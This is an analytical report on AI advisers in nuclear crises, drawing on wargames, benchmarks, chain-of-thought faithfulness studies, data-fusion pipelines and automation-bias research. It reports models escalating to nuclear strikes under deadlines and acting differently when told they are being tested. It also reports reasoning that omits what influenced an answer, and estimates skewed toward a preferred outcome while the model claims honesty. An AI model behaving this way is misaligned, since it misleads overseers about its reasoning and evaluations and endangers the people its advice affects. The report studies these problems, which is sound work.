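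A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only raise the level of violence, which biased the results towards escalation. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose steps of 450 or higher in at most 11 per cent of its moves. One such move is enough for a game to count towards the 95 per cent. An accurate headline would be that in 20 of 21 games at least one side made or threatened a nuclear attack at or above the tactical level, by choice or by accident.

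#### Deadlines and the first-strike scenario

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The deadline reversed the models' ranking. The table gives wins and losses and leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
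| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often made threats but rarely carried them out, and the other models learned to ignore them. In a typical one of these games, it escalated no further than step 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, its typical peak was step 900. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, noted that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike. Claude and Gemini, which had judged GPT-5.2 by its earlier restraint, repeatedly failed to predict such moves.

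The games cannot prove that the deadline alone caused this, as Payne acknowledges. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four scenarios with deadlines threatened the player's regime or country with destruction. Still, GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in the other two deadline scenarios, a race for resources and a territorial standoff. Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even though its instructions said that survival required a pre-emptive attack. The deadline probably did matter, but in an artificial way, because the game stopped when time ran out and a side that launched on the last turn never faced retaliation. In the naval confrontation, by contrast, the enemy would still have its remaining missiles when the six hours were up.

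Of the scenarios in these studies, the first-strike scenario comes closest to a pre-emptive attack as this report defines it. Each player was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Anyone who accepts these claims will strike, because the probability of attack is close to 1 and the benefit of striking first is enormous. The scenario therefore mostly tests whether a model accepts the claims.

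Gemini did not question the intelligence. It launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent had issued three final warnings in a row, and wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing", repeating the scenario's wording. In its game, Claude pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps and opened by pulling its forces back to their pre-crisis positions, though it later escalated and won. A commander who gave both models the same alarming reports could have received opposite advice on the first turn.

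### Single questions instead of games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. Of these, 76 concern escalation and the others concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each, the model must recommend a course of action to a named state, but the benchmark leaves out the opponent, the territory and the accidents. The escalation scenarios offer five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each question five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

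The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation responses, and nearly all of these were threats. ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest rate and GLM-4.7 the highest, and both are Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent.

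Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The two rates are not directly comparable because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a benchmark question gives it only one. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that having an opponent, a score and a deadline contributed heavily to the nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament.

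The benchmark's most useful result for military users may be how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was run again. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Many of the differences were small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But for 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share was 13 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A commander who sees a single nuclear recommendation cannot tell whether another run would have recommended a non-nuclear option.

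Staff could ask a model the same question five times and see whether the answers match. This would have revealed DeepSeek's inconsistency, since 78 per cent of its answers recommending nuclear use came from prompts on which its runs were split. But consistent answers are not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

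#### Which country, and in which words

Jensen and colleagues put different nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged across all models, nuclear options were recommended 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. They do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of responses they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

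In an earlier benchmark on general foreign policy, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, Jensen's group found that models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. The ranking of countries evidently depends on the questions asked. These differences between countries could matter most when an analyst asks a model what an enemy will do. If a model associates North Korea with nuclear threats, it may overestimate the probability of a North Korean attack and so strengthen the case for pre-emption, although neither benchmark tested forecasts.

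The researchers found a smaller effect when they added one statement that the crisis endangered the state's survival and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Mentioning a tactical strike instead of a strategic one affected only DeepSeek.

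The language of the prompt may also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) examined whether a language's cultural associations can strengthen restraint. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in the study recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

#### Limits of a fixed list

Four of the five escalation options involve threatening or using force. The list leaves out asking for more information, consulting an ally and sending a private message to the other side, any of which could be the best advice in a real crisis. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat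 in reserve.

Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', so it is unclear whether 8 or 23 per cent is high. Experts might also recommend nuclear threats in some of these scenarios. A model's restraint on one subject does not predict its advice on another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

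### Games in which the models held back

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson expected escalation because of the earlier studies but at first did not find it. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but ended the crisis without war.

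The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, the analysts instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Requiring Red to win had a much larger effect than giving it extra weapons, which made no visible difference. The analysts ran each version only a few times, so this is more a lead for further research than a finding.

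Panda and Reddie offer another explanation, based on the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation if AI players with similar training find peaceful solutions when nobody tells them to win.

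Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie mention this hypothesis but reverse it, describing RLHF as a possible cause of escalation. What little evidence exists favours Payne's version, because the model that escalated most in Rivera's game was the one without RLHF. League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate some of the possible causes of escalation. Researchers would run one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying only whether the player has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu.

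#### When restraint invites an attack

An adviser that recommends restraint does not necessarily give good advice. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game held at George Mason University in December 2023 about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, in which Chinese forces kept the US Navy from helping a disabled American destroyer. A team of people and an unmodified GPT-4 each played a committee of the US National Security Council facing this crisis. People also played China and responded to each committee separately.

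The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 relied on high-level diplomacy and mostly reacted to China's moves. China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan, to prepare for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's evident avoidance of confrontation encouraged the attack.

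This was a single game, and the people who played China were Americans. They were also present for some of the human committee's discussions, so they knew more about its resolve than about GPT-4's. The result resembles Payne's open-ended games, where opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint and it lost every time. However, Payne's scoring made that outcome likely because it gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Neither result shows how much restraint is too much, but both are reasons not to judge a military adviser only by how seldom it recommends force.

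*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports another case of restraint. In a game about the Arctic in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen military representatives of NATO countries. It blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard ships, cut oil exports and staged media footage, but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Kremlin. The organisers had given ChatGPT a scoring system that penalised escalation, which probably explains much of this restraint. An analyst who used such a model to predict Russian behaviour could become too confident that the crisis would stay limited.

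### Newer models and the effect of being tested

Most of these results come from models that developers had replaced by late 2026. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) is the most recent test and covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, though the leading developers have since released stronger ones. Each model played the leader of a country considering a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy, and rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high and low values of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost.

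The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing to start the war. The largest change was in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose rating dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. This model also gave the most consistent answers on escalation in the benchmark, so a model that answers consistently over repeated runs can still change its answers when the prompt changes.

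The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the ratings. The chance of success had the largest influence in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence in 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. The relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A buyer who ran an obvious safety test might therefore find that civilian deaths influenced a model's ratings most, then deploy it and get ratings that depend mostly on the chance of success.

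Chupilkin asked about a war of choice with no imminent attack, so the results cannot show whether the newer models are more or less inclined to strike pre-emptively than those in Payne's tournament. They do suggest that a test could make a model look better than it is if the test is easy to recognise. The model may have inferred from the added sentence what kind of answer was wanted, which need not involve deception.

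### From playing a leader to advising one

In most of these studies the model plays a head of state, with that leader's goals and sometimes a personality. Payne described Beta's premier to the models as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was at least partly following that description. The role does not fully explain the models' behavior, because each model kept its general style when it switched sides. But a model may respond differently when a staff officer asks it for three options and their drawbacks than when it plays a leader.

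The benchmark comes closer, because it asks for a recommendation to a state, but it allows only one choice from a short list and no follow-up questions. A military system would have its own instructions, access to classified documents and perhaps extra training, and Jensen and colleagues argue that each such system needs separate testing. Elbaum and Panter's results show how much even a small change in the instructions can affect a model's recommendations.

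League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures its tendency precisely but cannot show whether that tendency is sound. To judge that, researchers need to compare the results with a benchmark such as expert judgement or historical crises. When the crisis is historical, however, a model may repeat what happened instead of reasoning about the situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game.

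Based on these tests, a headquarters that asks a model for advice should treat three conditions as warning signs: a goal that only victory can satisfy, a deadline after which nothing seems to matter, and a list of options that mostly involve force. A real crisis can easily produce all three. Staff can at least remove the deadline from the question, include waiting and talks among the options, and compare the new answer with the original.

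None of these games shows how much a model's advice would sway the person who receives it. The only hint comes from the Taiwan game, in which GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human committee never considered. When the committee's members heard about these plans afterwards, they told Jaffer and Jones that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised them during the game.

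## Why commanders cannot see the reasoning behind a recommendation

Several unrelated problems can prevent a commander from learning why software recommended a first strike. The software may have calculated its recommendation from numbers that do not correspond to any reason. A language model may give reasons that had little to do with its answer. Programs that processed the data earlier may have dropped caveats about it, and the armed forces or the company that built the software may keep important facts secret. These problems need different remedies. For instance, publishing a model's code would not recover the missing source of an intelligence report.

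### Numbers without reasons

A neural network turns inputs into an output by multiplying and adding. During training, a program adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs match the training examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights or attaches a meaning to them.

A toy network shows the difficulty. Let L be 1 if the enemy's launchers have left their base and 0 if they have not, and let R be 1 if military radio traffic is heavy and 0 if it is light. The network calculates two intermediate values and combines them into an alarm score:

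u = max(0, L + R − 1)

v = max(0, L − R)

score = u + 3v

The score is 1 if the launchers move while the radios are busy, 3 if they move while the radios are quiet, and 0 if they stay at their base, whatever the radios are doing. Nothing in the network represents the idea that quiet radios suggest a surprise attack, though a reader might infer it from these scores. The network's numbers fitted the training examples, perhaps only because a storm had disrupted communications in the few cases where an attack followed.

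A person can work out what a network with so few numbers does and argue about whether that makes sense. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a language model in one of the tests described below, has 685 billion parameters, most of them weights. An engineer could print them all and still not know why the model recommended a strike.

Researchers can work around this by changing one input and seeing whether the output changes. This can show that a fact mattered, but not why, and it takes many runs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to study four fairly small models this way. They think identifying the key factors in a model's computation would require significant advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A headquarters with six hours to decide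 could test a few changed inputs, but not thousands.

### Written reasons that leave out an influence

Staff can ask a language model for its reasons in ordinary words, and many models also write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These notes can affect the answer because the model uses them as input when it continues. But something in the prompt can also influence the answer without appearing in the notes. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

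Researchers usually test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). After further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

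Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of those cases. Rates ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, looser judging and possibly an updated model. A faithfulness rate depends a good deal on the test, so buyers should not treat it as a fixed property of the model.

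One of the hints was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. A method that accepted almost any mention of the professor counted 97 per cent of the affected chains of thought as faithful. A stricter method, which required the reasoning to present the hint as something the answer depended on, counted only 54 per cent. Models apparently often mentioned the professor and then justified the answer on other grounds. A staff officer who tells a model that the admiral expects an attack gives it much the same kind of hint.

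Which text the commander reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

#### Influences that nobody planted

Ordinary details can sway a model in the same way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, changing one detail of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high, and its explanation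 for the approval was that good credit outweighed the debt. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a loan officer who saw only one would have no reason to object. An intelligence officer would be in the same position if a model described the same launcher movement as routine for one country and preparation for war for another.

Some researchers have argued that such omissions matter less on hard problems. If a model cannot reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning cannot be a story made up afterwards. Bürger and colleagues tested this with a medical task in which a model had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. They removed one fact about the patient and sampled up to 2,000 new answers. If the model is right with probability p₁ when it has the fact and p₀ when it does not, the share of its correct answers that depended on the fact is at least

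(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model's success rate is 50 per cent with a fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact was needed for at least a fifth of the correct answers. In cases where the model Qwen3-8B had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the diagnosis without written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers on average, but the model almost never named it as a factor. Sex may be a good clue to thyroid disease, so the model could be right for a good reason that the doctor never sees. The result may not carry over to the leading models, which are much larger than the ones tested.

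The leading models have shown a related fault in their estimates. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million. It revised its figure down several times while insisting it was being honest, and stopped at 36 million. Qwen3.6, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for the good side.

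Nobody has run this experiment with a probability of attack, and Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small. But the strike calculation described earlier also has a threshold. If a model's prompt includes the rule that an estimate above 60 per cent leads to a strike, the model could skew its estimate towards one result, perhaps giving too low a figure if it is cautious or too high a figure if it has instructions to win. Staff can reduce the danger by asking for the estimate without mentioning what depends on it.

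Another kind of test measures whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For most general-purpose models, this changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. The tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a text was positive or negative, which such models can often do without much reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about hard military problems. The answers of some models trained specifically to reason did depend on the written steps.

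Chains of thought can still be worth reading. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks by reading their reasoning. Such cheating takes planning, which tends to leave traces in the text, whereas a slight bias in judgement may not. A staff officer who finds a misread date or an arithmetic error in a model's notes has learned something useful. Finding no sign of bias is much weaker evidence that the advice is unbiased, because the influences in these experiments usually left no sign.

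### How a doubtful report becomes a firm line on a screen

Even a model that fully explained its reasoning could only describe the data it had received. In a large system, other programs have usually processed that data first. Probasco and colleagues found that companies such as Palantir, Scale AI and Anduril advertise products that combine data fusion, planning and prediction, so a report may pass through all three before a commander sees any result.

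Suppose a dock worker in the naval confrontation tells an intelligence officer that the enemy's crews are loading live missiles. The worker heard it from a cousin, who also mentioned an exercise. The officer records all this and notes that the source is new and untested. Before the report, analysts put the chance that the crews were loading live missiles at 20 per cent. They consider such a report three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false, so they raise the chance to 43 per cent.

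The dock worker has also talked to an allied intelligence service, which passes on the story without naming its source. Fusion software, which merges reports about the same event, finds two reports that agree on the time, place and activity. It treats them as independent and raises the chance to 69 per cent. The merged record has fields for location, equipment and number of sources, but no field for the cousin or the exercise.

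A language model then summarises several hundred such records for the morning briefing. It writes that multiple sources report live missiles being loaded. The sentence accurately describes the record, but a reader can no longer tell that the claim began as hearsay. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who studies how language models affect human thought, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". An experienced analyst who knew the intelligence officer's style might have noticed the hesitation in the original report.

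Finally, the software that ranks options accepts only a yes or no on whether the missiles are live, and it treats the summary as a yes. It puts the probability of an attack at 80 per cent if the missiles are live and 10 per cent if they are not, so the display shows 80 per cent and ranks a strike first.

If the system had kept the original doubt, it would have calculated 0.43 × 80 + 0.57 × 10, or about 40 per cent. Counting the dock worker twice raises this to 58 per cent, and treating a probability as a yes raises it to 80. Under the 60 per cent strike threshold from the earlier example, only the last figure is high enough to recommend an attack rather than waiting. No program malfunctioned, and an engineer who tested each one separately might have passed them all.

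The lost uncertainty would also have helped the commander decide what to do next. A figure of 80 per cent alone does not show which evidence to check. A display that gave 80 per cent if the dock worker was right and 10 per cent if not would show that the estimate depended on one unverified story. The commander would then know to ask the ally for its source or send a drone to look at the missiles.

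### Guesses that look like answers

A language model can also add false certainty of its own. Suppose an analyst asks whether the enemy's missile brigade has loaded live missiles in past exercises. If the model lacks that information, its answer may state this or may be a guess. A guess given as a confident "no" would appear to rule out the most innocent explanation for the dock worker's story, and it would look the same as an answer based on good records.

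Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions that they cannot answer correctly. In its October and November 2026 tests, leading models guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of such questions. These rates do not measure how much each model knows.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 30, or about 18, and declines to answer the remaining 12, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only 4 per cent of the 30, so about one in 71 of its answers is wrong. An analyst would have good reason to rely on the second model's answers and to check the first's, but the wording on the screen may be equally confident in both cases.

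The test covers facts that someone can look up, and a military system with access to classified files might guess less often. Answers about an enemy's plans are harder to assess, because nobody can check them until the crisis is over.

### What armed forces and companies keep from each other

The secrecy around military AI would remain even with better software. In late 2024, Claude became available on a platform run by the defence software company Palantir for material classified up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model inside classified systems. The Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

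Anthropic could not see what military users did with its model. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that the company learned only afterwards that the armed forces had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. A company official said its chief worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. A developer that cannot see how its product is used cannot notice when it does a military task badly, so it cannot warn the people who rely on it. A former senior military official guessed that the AI companies had one or two people on site, if any, to help users.

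The arrangement became public because of a dispute. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon, which wanted them for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued in an April court filing that it cannot see its models or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). That claim helped Anthropic's case, since the government had suggested that the company might interfere with military operations. But S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer did not dispute a similar statement at a hearing. In August a federal judge struck down one of two such designations, and in September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

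The April filing also pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before using them. Testing helps only if it covers the task at hand and the results reach the commander's headquarters. Secrecy rules can keep the results from getting there even within one army, because an officer may be cleared to use a system but not to read the report on its failures.

Companies also withhold some of the reasoning, and for most commercial models Betley and colleagues could read only summaries of the chain of thought. When they examined the full text for Claude Opus 4.8, they found that it disclosed less than the summaries, which sometimes included a statement, missing from the full text, that the donation threshold had influenced the estimate. An officer who reads such a summary is one step further from the calculation and may think the model is more open than it is. Outsiders see even less, and The Intercept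 had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

The dispute also changed which AI models Maven uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that Maven had moved to other companies' models months before. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

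None of these remarks is about accuracy. An analyst who had spent a year learning where Claude tended to go wrong would have to start again with a new model, which might guess more or less often. In Payne's first-strike games, two models reacted in opposite ways to the same alarming intelligence. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Staff with several models can compare their answers, though agreement means less if the models learned from similar data.

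### Whether human analysts are easier to understand

Commanders have always relied on people whose minds they cannot inspect. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) argues that this makes the usual complaint about AI's opacity one-sided. Kovite, a lawyer and US Army reserve officer, cites experiments showing how little people know about the causes of their own choices. In one, people memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but they attributed the choice to the box or their mother's habits. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographs and then had to justify their choice. When the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

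The first experiment closely resembles the hint tests on language models and had similar results. People are better at identifying what influenced them when the influence is noticeable and seems plausible to them. Otherwise they give a sensible reason that may be false, as the models did in the loan applications.

Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported the 1983 missile warning as a malfunction. Petrov explained that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense, that the system was new, that the warning had passed its checks suspiciously fast and that ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision.

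Even if Kovite is right, Petrov's reasons were useful. A superior officer could have called the radar station to ask whether any missiles had appeared on radar, and the answer would have mattered whatever had caused Petrov's judgement. For a single decision, a commander mainly needs reasons that someone can check against other evidence. A language model can supply those too, if the system has kept the sources. The true causes of a judgement matter more when the commander has to decide whether to trust the same adviser next time, and neither people nor models reliably report those causes.

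The commander can still question an analyst, who may remember that the dock worker was nervous or that the allied report used the same odd phrase. An analyst also has a reputation to lose and a track record that colleagues know. But these advantages are easy to exaggerate. The American analysts who dismissed Soviet fears in 1984 were experienced, and the KGB's London officers sent alarming reports that they themselves did not believe. A headquarters may also have no reliable record of how often its analysts have been right about rare events such as surprise attacks.

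Models are easier to examine than people in one respect, because researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, while an analyst would remember the first version. Kovite hoped that software able to explain itself would become more transparent than people. The 2026 experiments give little support to that hope where it rests on a model's own account, but they show that outsiders can discover influences the account leaves out. Outsiders have to do this before a crisis, using the version of the model that the headquarters will use.

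## Automation bias in aviation, medicine and air defence

A wrong recommendation to strike does harm only if someone acts on it. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s how often people follow wrong advice from machines, mostly with pilots and doctors. These jobs suit experiments because researchers know the right answer to each test case and can plant errors in the advice. Researchers cannot do that with a real first strike, so much of what is known about the risk of commanders following wrong advice comes from studies of pilots and doctors, along with a few military accidents.

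### Two errors and their causes

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something it did not flag. In either case, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the bias weak if people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong if they have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Requiring officers to check a second source could help with weak bias but would do little about strong bias.

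*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and earlier explanations for automation bias. People tend to avoid the effort of checking, especially when the machine's work is hard to verify. They also check less when a machine's good record has led them to trust it. Busy people move their attention to tasks that the machine is not doing for them, but the bias also appears when people have only one task, so divided attention cannot be the whole cause. Another explanation, which the flight experiments below tested, is that people feel less responsible for a job once a machine shares it.

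*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites older work showing that people tend to side with a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A commander facing a first nuclear crisis has little experience to support confidence in their own judgement.

### The flight-simulation experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a basic flight simulator and 80 student volunteers in the best-known experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details.

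The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The eight flights, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

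Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided students also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still prevented more errors than it caused. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the many events that it handled correctly.

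On average, the students thought the aid caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Within the group, however, students who believed it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Those who felt it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors, and the correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some who had relied on the aid may have been justifying what they had just done.

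Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either error. Neither did telling students to verify all of the aid's output, or displaying the word "Verify" next to each of its instructions. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so their attention was often elsewhere, as it might be in a busy headquarters.

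Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. An inquiry that relies on a crew's memory may therefore conclude that the crew had more consistent evidence than it did.

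### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists were asked to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

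| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the X-rays unaided, so the gap in each row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated and that the researchers chose its error rate.

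*Automation bias in action*, a more recent study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a real commercial AI product and did include unaided readings. The ten readers came from Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed the X-rays alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

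Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes this to a narrower visual search. But on these cases the readers' eyes settled on points in the image only about 6 per cent less often, and stayed on each point for about 4 per cent less time. That change seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it.

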